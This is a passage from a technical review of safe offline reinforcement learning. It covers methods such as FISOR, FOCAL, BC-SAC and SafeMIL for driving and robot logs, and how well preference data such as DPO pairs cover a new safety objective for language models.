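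The wide safety margin also makes the simulation easier. If the cost function counts anything within 25 metres of the obstacle as unsafe, a car braking from 30 metres enters the unsafe zone after about three steps instead of 20, so the prediction model's errors have fewer steps to accumulate. In the main experiments, Xue and colleagues simulated one step from each recorded state. Simulating five steps raised the mean cost to 4.41, mostly because predictions were poor on the navigation tasks.

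Choosing the margin takes some trial and error. For one navigation task, the rule was to stay at least 0.3 metres from a hazard. The language model's first function used roughly that distance and flagged 2 percent of the safe data. Its second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40 percent of the safe data, and its final function used 0.45 metres. Such a rule works only if the log records the relevant quantity. In a running task, the log recorded the robot's speed at the end of each step, but the robot could break the limit during the step, so the first function missed 2 of the 100 unsafe samples. Xue and colleagues say the system cannot yet handle camera images.

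### Keeping some of the violations

A November 2026 test had a more favourable result with data that were only partly filtered. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCAL, a method that estimates feasibility in much the same way as FISOR, then trains the policy to increase the reward in states estimated to be feasible and to reduce violations elsewhere. With the full datasets, FOCAL met the cost limit on all 26 tasks in the paper's main comparison.

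They wanted to know how FOCAL would perform with few violations. On the tasks they chose, episodes with no cost made up less than 3 percent of the data, too few to train on, so they kept the 20 percent of episodes with the lowest cost. Those episodes still had an average cost between 10 and 19. On the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, for example, 449 episodes with an average cost of 10.46 have a total cost of about 4,700.

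The table compares results on the three tasks in this test with Xue and colleagues' results on the same tasks. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

| Running task | FOCAL, all data | FOCAL, lowest-cost 20% | FISOR, no violations | FISOR with PROCO, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.81 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.00 | 1.01 / 10.47 | 0.52 / 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.27 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 3.23 | 0.11 / 0.07 |
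| Half-Cheetah | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.00 | 1.03 / 16.13 | 0.48 / 0.00 |

FOCAL stayed safe with a fifth of the episodes, but its reward fell sharply on two tasks. FOCAL and FISOR differ in other ways, so the table cannot show how much of the contrast comes from the remaining violations.

Keswani and colleagues tested FISOR on the full data for nine of the tasks that Xue and colleagues used, which allows a cleaner comparison. With violations in the data, FISOR was safe on all nine tasks, with a mean reward of 0.33 and a mean cost of 0.39. Without violations, it was safe on none, and its mean reward rose to 0.53 while its mean cost rose to 12.5. Adding PROCO made it safe on all nine again, but the mean reward was only 0.15. The two teams used somewhat different settings, but a difference this large is hard to explain without the missing violations. Restoring a few violations did not solve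 the problem, since FISOR's mean cost was still about 7 when Xue and colleagues put back 10 percent of the unsafe data on all 17 tasks.

Violations are also relatively easy to avoid in the three tasks in FOCAL's low-violation test. A robot just below a speed limit can usually slow down, whereas one heading for an obstacle may already be unable to stop. The test therefore provides little evidence about logs with many states from which a violation is unavoidable. Even with full data, FOCAL's estimates were unreliable near danger. On three other tasks, it classified the chosen action as feasible in 12.5 to 25.7 percent of the steps that were later followed by a violation.

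### Why safe records did not produce safe policies

These failures seem to conflict with the safety theorem of Li, Misra and colleagues. The theorem applies when the learner is sufficiently pessimistic, its data cover only safe states, and some policy can stay within those states.

The theorem does not require labels for doomed states, because a policy that enters one must later go outside what the data covers. But the learner has to treat whatever follows the end of a shortened episode as unknown.

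Suppose an episode has 12 steps. A car that brakes early earns 0.5 per step and finishes with 6. A car that carries on earns 1 per step for eight steps and then crashes, and the company deletes all records from the crash onwards. If the learner treats the last remaining record as an ordinary end to the episode, it values carrying on at 8 and prefers it to braking. If it assumes a reward of −1 for each of the four missing steps, it values carrying on at 4 and brakes. Any assumed reward below −0.5 per missing step would lead it to brake.

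Deleting the whole episode would remove the crash and the states from which it was unavoidable, but it could leave very little data. On the Ant task, fewer than 70 of about 2,200 episodes have no cost. Xue and colleagues write only that they removed all unsafe data, which could mean whole episodes or single steps. Single steps seem more likely, at least on the running tasks, because so few episodes have no cost and because they say they preserved varied levels of feasibility. If they removed single steps, the data still contained many of the steps leading up to violations, and the result would depend on how each algorithm handled the gaps.

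It is also uncertain whether the remaining data supported a completely safe policy. FISOR's success with the full datasets shows that a policy trained on them can stay within the cost limit. But that limit allows an average cost of 10 per episode, while the theorem requires a policy that can remain among the safe records for the whole episode. In navigation tasks, removing the unsafe steps may have left gaps in some of the routes such a policy would need.

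Insufficient pessimism is the best-supported explanation. FISOR and CAPS learn values from recorded actions and then imitate the actions that score well. The theorem requires a large penalty for leaving the data, but this approach only discourages unfamiliar actions. Behavioural cloning has no such penalty at all. In a case study, Xue and colleagues plotted the states FISOR visited when a robot had to circle between two boundaries. The policy left the region covered by the data and entered unsafe areas. A learner that met the theorem's conditions would very rarely do this.

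The experiment therefore does not refute the theorem. It did not include ATAC or PSPI, the two algorithms in Li, Misra and colleagues' tests that have proven guarantees. Running both on the same data, once with whole episodes removed and once with single steps removed, would show whether stronger pessimism is enough. It may not be, since a few of the policies in Li, Misra and colleagues' tests were unsafe after similar filtering.

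A learner that estimates feasibility instead of relying on pessimism needs different data. Wang and Zhang prove that, in a deterministic environment, their method recovers a set of safe states without including any doomed ones if two main conditions hold. From every state in the set, the behaviour policy must have at least some positive probability α of taking a safe step that stays in the set. The learner must also estimate the probability of a safe continuation accurately enough to distinguish α from zero.

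If drivers brake in time on 5 percent of occasions, an estimate that is off by one percentage point is acceptable. If they brake in time on only 0.9 percent, the rate at which cars slowed in the road log, the same error is too large. If the company has deleted every crash, the log has no examples of a state with no safe continuation, so the learner has no evidence for estimating a probability of zero. Deleting violations can therefore help a learner that relies on staying within the data and prevent one that relies on recognizing danger from working.

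A company that cannot restore the crashes to its log may still know why each recording stopped. If a safety driver took over at 30 metres to prevent a collision, the company can label that moment unsafe, and a feasibility method can propagate the label to earlier states. The company needs to know the reason because an interruption does not always indicate danger. In the earlier courier log, dispatchers took over from careful riders only because the riders were late.

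## Reusing human demonstrations for a safety objective

Many of the logs that companies want to reuse are *demonstrations*, records of people doing a task well. They are close to ideal data for the objective the demonstrators were pursuing, with C\* near 1. They can be poor data for a different objective, and can be worse the more skilled the demonstrators were.

### Skill at the old objective

Suppose a courier repeatedly chooses between two streets, and one is better by Δ under the old objective. In a common model of imperfect skill, the courier chooses each street with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where a larger β means more skill. C\* is then 1 + e^(−βΔ) for the old objective and 1 + e^(βΔ) for a new objective that favours the other street.

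| Skill, β | Advantage of the old best street, Δ | C\*, old objective | C\*, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.007 | 149 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.00005 | 22,000 |

Doubling the rider's skill barely improves the data for the old objective but makes coverage about 150 times worse for the new one. Learning the new objective requires examples of the behaviour that counted as a mistake under the old one.

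Real demonstrators' errors are less neat than this, and two objectives usually agree on most decisions. A fast rider and a careful one both keep their balance and stop for lorries, so the fast rider's records are still useful for those parts of the task. Problems arise only in decisions where the objectives conflict. There, a cloned policy copies whatever people did, including what *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) calls their bad behaviours.

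### Failures, near-failures and recoveries

Even demonstrators who care about safety leave gaps in the data. They seldom crash, so their records contain little evidence about which actions cause crashes. They also avoid the situations that come just before a crash, where the right action is hardest to guess from nearby examples. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) describes a car turning left across the path of an oncoming one. The turning car should go if the oncoming car is slow, but stop if the oncoming car is slightly faster. A network that has learned to vary its actions smoothly may do something in between.

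Their remedy used demonstrations recorded under different objectives. They cloned one policy from aggressive driving and another from timid driving, then used reinforcement learning in a simulator to decide when to follow each. The combination was safer and more efficient than the cloned policies in two driving simulators. However, the method needs examples of timid driving, which a log of hurried drivers may not contain.

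Recoveries are missing for a similar reason. A driver who never drifts towards the kerb leaves no record of how to steer back, which a cloned policy will sometimes need to do. However, in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a policy cloned from about 3.3 hours of driving by a simulator's autopilot sometimes returned to the road after large deviations, although its data contained no recoveries. The car was alone on the road and the policy had not yet been tested systematically, so this shows that recovery is possible without examples, but not that it is reliable.

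A company with a deployed system can fill some of these gaps by recording what people do when they take over from it. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) tested this on five kinds of difficult driving scenario. The original system succeeded 70.87 percent of the time. Imitating the takeovers raised this to 75.30 percent, and correcting them before learning from them raised it to 81.60 percent, so people taking over in an emergency are evidently not ideal demonstrators either. In one case, the original system braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit a pedestrian, while the improved one braked earlier and at about 3.8. From 10 metres per second, the harder braking shortens the stopping distance from 20 metres to about 13.

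### Waymo's 2022 study

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested how much a safety reward could add to a large set of demonstrations. They treated more than 100,000 miles of driving by Waymo's vehicles in San Francisco as expert demonstrations and cut them into 10-second segments. To find the difficult segments, they trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labelled examples. It predicted whether one of Waymo's existing planners would have a collision or near miss if a simulator replayed the segment.

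Their method, BC-SAC, maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\bigl[\log\pi(a|s)\bigr].$$

The second term rewards the policy for giving high probability to the recorded actions. The reward R covers only safety. It penalizes the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge, and the penalty grows as the distance shrinks.

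The table shows results after training on the hardest tenth of the segments. A failure means colliding or leaving the road, and progress is the distance covered along the route relative to the recorded vehicle.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in a simulator (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
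| Safety reward only (SAC) | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and safety reward (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38 percent less often than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods. On the full range of segments, it failed slightly more often than MGAIL, so the safety reward helped only where demonstrations were scarce. The car also covered less distance with BC-SAC, but in a further test, adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety.

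The logs supplied the actions to imitate, the starting scenes and the movements of everyone else on the road. Because a simple model of steering and acceleration predicts where a car will go, the simulator could generate the consequences of actions that no recorded driver had taken, including collisions. MGAIL trained in the simulator without any reward, and its result lies about halfway between those of cloning and BC-SAC. This suggests that simulator training and the reward contributed about equally to the improvement over cloning, although the algorithms differ in other ways.

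Other vehicles in the simulator repeated their recorded movements even if the car was now in their way, so the simulator could not show how other people would have reacted. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each method and attributed 15 of BC-SAC's and 6 of MGAIL's to this problem. Some of those collisions might not happen on a real road, where drivers brake. But a policy could also learn to rely on gaps that real drivers would close.

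### Driving research since then

The Waymo study needed a simulator during training, so it doesn't show what a new safety objective can achieve with the logs alone. Guillen-Perez (2025) tested this more directly in *From Imitation to Optimization*, by labelling recorded driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short traffic scenes, with a new reward. The reward favours progress along the route and penalizes harsh manoeuvres and a short time to collision with the vehicle ahead. On 1,000 new scenes, a policy trained on the relabelled logs with Conservative Q-learning had a collision rate 7.4 times lower than that of the best cloned policy and a success rate 3.2 times higher.

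The time-to-collision penalty probably matters because it can be calculated in ordinary traffic, so it doesn't depend on recorded crashes. But the comparison changed both the learning method and the objective. Li, Misra and colleagues found that pessimistic methods can beat cloning even with wrong rewards, so some of the improvement may have come from staying within the data rather than from the safety labels.

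Other researchers have changed the data. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) argues that even expert driving logs need extra weight on their critical moments. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) describes a dataset collected with a mix of driving policies, including noisy and random ones. Episodes could end in collisions or off the road, and those with random driving lasted an average of 7.6 frames. Such records are useless for imitation, but they contain failures that are missing from skilled drivers' data.

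Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars to reach their destinations while sharing the road with copies of themselves. The reward was 1 for arriving and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. A second term kept each car's policy close to one cloned from a small amount of human driving. The table shows how often the cars caused a collision when the surrounding traffic followed recorded human movements.

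| Driving imitated | Imitation only | Self-play, with imitation where available |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – |

Self-play with 30 minutes of demonstrations led to fewer than half as many collisions as imitation with 52 days of them. Demonstrations also made the collisions milder. For a policy trained without them, 23.3 percent of collisions involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0 percent for a policy trained with them.

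Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that the human data steers the cars towards conventions people recognize, while about 60 years of simulated driving covers far more situations than the logs do. If so, the demonstrations no longer have to provide that coverage. But the 30-minute figure doesn't count all the human data, because the simulator also took its maps, starting positions and destinations from the Waymo scenes. On the 200 hardest scenes, the collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent.

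### What demonstrations reveal about limits

A company can use demonstrations to work out a safety limit that nobody wrote down, rather than as behaviour to copy. But a limit affects what people do only where breaking it would have helped them. If a courier in a hurry spends four extra minutes riding round a park, the path through it is probably off limits, but a courier whose destination is on the near side of the park provides no evidence either way. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) presents an algorithm that uses such evidence and analyses how much of an unsafe region safe demonstrations can reveal.

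A log of fast deliveries may therefore be informative about rules that slow riders down, such as staying off the pavement, but it is uninformative about rules that a rider in a hurry would have no reason to break. It also can't reveal a limit the riders never obeyed, which is often the case when a company writes a new safety objective.

Inferring a limit from a detour normally requires knowing what the demonstrator wanted. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, found a way round this. Their guarantee rests on three main assumptions:

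1. Every demonstrator stays within the same limits, although their goals may differ.
2. Each cost is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights.
3. The learner knows each demonstrator's average total of every feature, or can estimate it from enough episodes.

Let f(π) be the list of feature totals for a policy π. A cost with weights φ then has the value φᵀf(π), and a policy is safe if this is at most some limit κ. Suppose a new policy's totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals, with weights λᵢ that are non-negative and add up to 1. Then

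$$\phi^{\top}f(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi^{\top}f(\pi_i)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,\kappa=\kappa.$$

This holds for every cost whose limit the demonstrators respected, so the learner doesn't need to know φ or κ. The set of all such weighted averages is the *convex hull* of the demonstrators' totals.

For example, suppose the features are close passes per delivery and minutes spent riding above 25 kilometres per hour. Three couriers average (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5), so the hull is the triangle with those corners.

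| New policy | In the triangle? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | Yes | Yes, under any limits the three couriers kept |
| (4, 4) | No | Yes if each feature may reach 5, no if their sum may not exceed 6 |
| (0, 0) | No | No guarantee |

The first policy mixes the three couriers' behavior, with weights of a quarter, a quarter and a half. Both versions of the rule fit all three couriers, so their records can't show whether the second policy is safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is true of every policy outside the hull, so the hull is the largest set of policies that anyone can call safe without further assumptions.

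The method doesn't assume that less of a feature is better, which is why the last row looks absurd when a courier with no close passes and no fast riding is presumably the safest of all. If the firm knows that neither feature ever makes a delivery safer, it can add every policy with lower totals than some point in the triangle.

Without that knowledge, the hull can't produce a policy safer than the safest demonstrator. A weighted sum always reaches its lowest value over a triangle at a corner. Minimizing close passes within this triangle therefore gives an average of 1, which two couriers already achieved. The guarantee helps a company pursue a new goal within the old limits, but it doesn't help one that wants stricter limits.

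The hull can also be too small to contain the best safe policy for the new goal. Lindner and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, it will contain one if the demonstrators are optimal or nearly optimal for varied rewards. The proof assumes that the new reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. If all the couriers wanted speed, the proof does not cover a firm that wants something else.

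An alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would make the demonstrations optimal, but optimizing that reward can produce an unsafe policy. Suppose a courier may use each of two streets for at most half of all deliveries, so the only safe policy is to split deliveries evenly between them. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must be the same for both streets, so always using one street is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit.

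In a simulated junction, the team inferred limits from cars turning left and right, then trained a car to go straight on. The convex-hull method stayed safe and performed well with about 200 demonstrations. When the optimizer found no policy in the hull, the car stood still. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely. The simulated demonstrators obeyed all the limits by design, but it is hard to confirm that real drivers did so from a log in which violations are rare. The method also has to find a policy with the required feature totals, and its ability to do this from a fixed log still depends on the log's coverage.

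### Adding a few bad examples

Some companies can't assume that all their demonstrators were safe but can identify some who weren't. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, combine a small set of bad episodes with a large unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. The method needs no reward or cost for individual steps:

1. Draw 128 short clips from the bad episodes and 128 from the unlabelled ones.
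2. Train a network to give each state and action a cost, so that the bad group has the higher total.
3. Clone the unlabelled episodes, giving less weight to those with a high estimated cost.

Using groups makes the comparison more reliable, because a single unlabelled episode may be as dangerous as a bad one. Even if only 5 percent of unlabelled episodes are safe, a group of 128 has a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one safe episode.

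The team tested SafeMIL on six tasks from the DSRL benchmark, with 50 bad episodes and 200 unlabelled ones. The table shows SafeMIL's average cost per episode minus the average cost of a method that had the true rewards and costs.

| Task | Cloning all unlabelled data | Best rival method | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
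| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Reaching goals | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Circling between boundaries | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was the safest method on four tasks, but on the circling task its safety cost was about eight times that of a method that learned to prefer unlabelled episodes to bad ones.

The SafeMIL experiments always used 50 bad episodes. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) varied the number, using 50, 20, 10 and 5 on the circling task. Like SafeMIL, OSIL learns a cost from comparisons, but it trains the policy to avoid high long-term cost as well as to imitate. Safety gradually worsened as the number of bad episodes fell, although OSIL remained safer than the competing methods at every size. The team attributes the decline to smaller sets covering fewer kinds of bad behaviour. Safety also declined when some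 of the supposedly bad episodes were ordinary ones, and when there were fewer unlabelled episodes.

The kind of bad example mattered too. In the main experiments, the bad episodes had high rewards as well as high costs, so they differed from the rest mainly in being dangerous. On two tasks, the team instead used bad episodes with low rewards, and none of the methods learned a safe policy. There are many ways to do a task badly, and a small sample makes it hard to tell which are dangerous.

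These methods reduce the need for labels, but they still depend on safe behaviour in the unlabelled data. In the SafeMIL tests, the unlabelled set included episodes from the safest quarter of the benchmark's data, whose average cost was between about 10 and 16. If every courier in a firm's log took risks to save time, a system trained with less weight on the worst couriers would still learn to take risks. The bad examples also have to cover the relevant dangers. If a firm used only its accident reports, the system might learn to avoid the junctions where riders had crashed but still pass too close to pedestrians, because none had complained.

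## Preference data and new safety objectives in language models

Chatbot developers rely heavily on *preference pairs*. Each record holds a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a person or another model preferred. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so an episode is a single decision. This removes one difficulty of the courier log, where a new route could lead to junctions nobody had recorded. The other difficulty remains, because the labels compare only responses that some model or person wrote.

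Most analyses assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the preference between two responses depends only on the difference in their rewards:

$$\Pr(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\bigr)}.$$

If one response's reward is 1 higher than the other's, people choose it 73 percent of the time. A company with a new safety objective can relabel its old pairs by asking people which response is safer.

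### A new reward gives a new target

Training normally starts from a base policy π₀, the model as it was before preference training, and charges a penalty for moving away from it. The objective is the average reward minus γ times the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the new policy's own responses. As Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, set out, the best policy for this objective has a simple form:

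$$\pi^{*}(y|x)\propto\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\gamma\bigr).$$

A new reward therefore gives a new target, and the data have to cover that target.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller they can take. The base model names a dose straight away in 999 of 1,000 responses, and in the other one it first asks which medicines the person already takes. People who rated responses under the old objective liked quick answers, but the new safety objective favours asking first. The table uses γ = 0.1, at the upper end of the range Kim and colleagues describe as usual.

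| Reward of the safe response minus the usual one | Target probability of the safe response | C\* for data from the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (old objective) | 0.0007% | 1.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 129 |
| 1 | 96% | 957 |

The strength of the penalty matters as much as the reward. With γ = 1, the reward in the last row would give a target probability of only 0.27 percent and a C\* of 2.7.

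Suppose the company has 10,000 old pairs for prompts like this one, with both responses drawn from the base model. Only about 20 of them compare a safe response with a usual one, so only those are useful when all 10,000 are relabelled for safety. If the true difference in reward is 1, an estimate from those 20 has a standard error of about 0.5. The target divides rewards by γ, which magnifies the error. An estimate of 0.5 instead of 1 would lead the company to train a model that asks the question 13 percent of the time instead of 96. A reward model can also learn from other prompts, if their features cover the relevant differences.

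A company can in principle calculate how much training would raise average reward before it starts. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the increase at the target is exactly γ times the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the last row of the table, this comes to 0.1 × 9.56, or 0.956. The paper also gives a formula for estimating the gain using only samples from the base model and their rewards. However, 1,000 samples have a 37 percent chance of containing no safe response, and the estimated gain would then be zero.

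### Finding the safe response by sampling

The simplest way to apply a new reward is *best-of-N sampling*, which requires no training. It draws N responses from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. In the painkiller example, the chance that the draws include the safe response is 9.5 percent for N = 100, 63 percent for N = 1,000, and 95 percent for N = 3,000.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, describe how well a model π̂ suits this method by its *coverage profile*. For a comparison policy π, it is

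$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)}\ge N\right].$$

The profile is the share of π's responses that π produces at least N times as often as the model does, so a small value is good. If π always gives the safe response, and does so 1,000 times as often as the base model, the profile is 1 for N up to 1,000 and 0 for any larger N.

Chen and colleagues prove that the profile determines how well best-of-N works on pass-or-fail tasks. When the number of draws is proportional to N, the success rate falls short of π's by an amount of the same order as the profile. A model with a poor profile seldom draws good responses, so best-of-N will miss them even if the reward is perfectly accurate.

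The profile is less sensitive to rare responses than C\*, which depends on the single worst ratio. If π uses one phrasing 1 percent of the time and the model never produces it, C\* is infinite, but the profile rises by only 0.01. This is a weakness when rare failures cause serious harm. A response that matters in one conversation in 10,000 can change the profile by at most 0.0001, however much harm its absence would cause.

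Developers usually judge language models by how well they predict text, which can mislead them about coverage. In an experiment with a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data kept improving during training while coverage sometimes worsened. The saved version with the best prediction score may therefore not be the best starting point for a later objective. The coverage profile usually can't be measured, because it depends on the true probabilities behind the data. Chen and colleagues propose choosing among saved versions with a tournament that checks whether any rival gives much higher probability to the recorded responses.

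Their theory assumes that the training data already cover the later task. If a correct response has a 10 percent chance under the data, and the model's profile relative to the data is ε at N/10, the loss is about 10ε. By the same reasoning, if a safe response has a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 1,000ε, where ε is now the profile at N/1,000. Keeping the loss at 5 percent would then require ε to be 0.00005.

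In a simple example from the paper, every response is 0 or 1, and 1 has a small probability p. The model estimates p as the frequency of 1s in its sample. If p is 0.001 and the sample has 1,000 responses, there is a 37 percent chance that the sample contains no 1s. In that case, the model gives 1 a probability of zero, so the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model is infinite. But the coverage profile is only 0.001, because the model misses a thousandth of the data distribution.

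Chen and colleagues consider it good news that a model can have useful coverage even when its prediction error looks terrible. But the same model is useless if a new safety objective makes the missing response the right one. Relative to a policy that always answers 1, the missing response, the model's coverage profile is 1 at every N, and no amount of sampling will produce that response. A real language model seldom gives any response a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in a billion would be almost as bad.

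The profile can also be too pessimistic because it treats every wording as a separate response. A question about other medicines can be worded in thousands of ways, and a company needs only one of them. For reasoning tasks, Chen and colleagues suggest a weaker measure that counts only the final answer. They leave measures based on meaning to future work.

### Training on the old pairs alone

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a policy π on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats γ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the reward and adjusts π so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. The older approach trains a reward model on the pairs, then samples new responses from the current policy and uses reinforcement learning to raise their predicted reward. Both start from the same pairs, and researchers initially described them as equivalent.

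*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and online RLHF need different coverage. DPO has a guarantee only if the base policy gives every possible response a probability of at least 1/C, for some constant C. This condition, called all-policy coverage, is impractical for long text unless the model generalizes, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C must be at least about 10⁴⁷ for ten-token responses.

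The counterexample has three responses, one of which the base policy never gives. Suppose the other two have equal rewards and a base probability of 50 percent each. With γ = 0.1, a policy whose implied rewards are only 0.01 too low gives each of them 45.2 percent. The remaining 9.5 percent goes to the third response, which the data don't cover. This error does not affect DPO's training loss, which depends only on the comparison between the two recorded responses. But the KL divergence from the base policy is infinite, so the policy has the worst possible score on the objective.

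Reinforcement learning avoids this failure because it samples from the current policy and so penalizes any response that the base policy would not give. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the final KL divergence is at most 2R/γ, and the base policy has to cover only policies within that distance. In the painkiller example, with R = 1, the limit is 20. The target in the last row of the table is within that limit, at a distance of 6.4, so the required coverage is still at least 957. Sampling new responses also doesn't supply new labels, so the reward model still learns from the old pairs, which contain 20 useful comparisons.

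DPO can sometimes generalize beyond its dataset. Song and colleagues describe a case in which the best response is missing from the data, but shared features allow DPO to raise its probability correctly. They also propose a compromise, HyPO, which trains on the old pairs as DPO does but measures the KL divergence on new, unlabelled responses. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. A company that can run its model but cannot afford new labels could use this method, although it limits drift and does not fill gaps in the preferences.

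Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that several preference methods, including DPO, can fail even when the policy stays close to its starting point. Their analysis allows the preference pairs to come from a different model, as pairs in an old dataset often do.

- In their first case, the data cover the best response well but include a poor response once. People choose a response that is worse by 1 about 27 percent of the time, so the poor response may win its only comparison. Training then raises its probability too much.
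- In their second case, the initial model already behaves well, but the data contain its best response only once. If that response loses by chance, training makes the model worse.

In each case, the final policy has a nearly 10 percent chance of losing more than 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, however many pairs the dataset contains. The second case is especially relevant to safety, because one unlucky label could make a model that has learned to ask about other medicines stop asking. Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy combines pessimism about poorly covered responses with a rule that gradually reduces the influence of untrustworthy labels. It beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares responses with those of a reference model.

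### Fresh responses from the current policy

Kim and colleagues calculate how much a company loses by keeping its old preference pairs. They prove that, in the worst case, any method restricted to n pairs from the base policy has an error of at least order C/n, where C describes the base policy's coverage, measured in features. The error is the KL divergence between the target and the learned policy. If another model generated the pairs, C describes that model's coverage instead. Relabelling the same pairs cannot lower this bound.

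They compare this with *on-policy* training, where in each round the current policy writes new pairs, a judge labels them, and DPO updates the policy. The first batch has to be large enough to overcome the base policy's poor coverage. After that, the policy is closer to the target, so its next batch is more informative. In the painkiller example, if the first round raised the probability of the safe response to 13 percent, the next 10,000 pairs would contain about 2,250 useful comparisons instead of about 20.

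A method using only old pairs needs at least about C/ε² of them to reduce the error in the policy's parameters to ε. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), where R is an upper bound on the distance between the base policy's parameters and the target's. The table uses C = 1,000 and R = 4 and ignores constants and other logarithms.

| Error ε | Old pairs only | Fresh pairs in each round |
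|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 160,000 |

On-policy training still needs about C pairs at the start, because the first batch comes from the base policy. Kim and colleagues show how to remove this requirement by drawing half of each batch from a distribution chosen in advance to cover every feature direction. Training then takes two rounds, and the number of pairs no longer depends on the base policy's coverage. In practice, this would mean writing responses that the model seldom gives and asking people to compare them.

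The experiments support the theory, though none involves a change of objective. On a summarization task, DPO stopped improving after one pass through a fixed set of pairs and sometimes got worse, while on-policy DPO kept improving for five rounds. The team also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general conversation, with an existing reward model as the judge. The original model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 32.0 percent. Three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3 percent, while on-policy DPO reached 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 percent over three rounds. The on-policy method also received new labels in every round, so part of its advantage may come from having more labels.

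The judge has to represent the new objective, because the policy converges to whatever the judge prefers. The penalty also needs care. REBEL penalizes distance from the previous round's policy instead of the base policy, and its win rate fell after the third round. Kim and colleagues point out that this kind of penalty compounds the reward. After K rounds with the same γ, the target is proportional to π₀ exp(Kr/γ), which is equivalent to dividing γ by K. A safe response with an advantage of 0.2 would have a probability of 0.7 percent after one round and 96 percent after five. Any error in the reward would compound in the same way.

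### A safety limit learned from preferences

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, apply constrained offline learning to preference pairs that carry two labels each, for example one for helpfulness and one for safety. From these, the learner estimates two rewards, r₁ and r₂, and maximizes the first, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average of the second above a threshold. The best policy is

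$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)\propto\pi_0(y|x)\exp\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\lambda r_2(x,y)}{\gamma}\right),$$

where λ is the weight that just satisfies the threshold. The learner only has to search for one number. As with the road log, a stricter safety threshold requires better coverage of rare safe responses.

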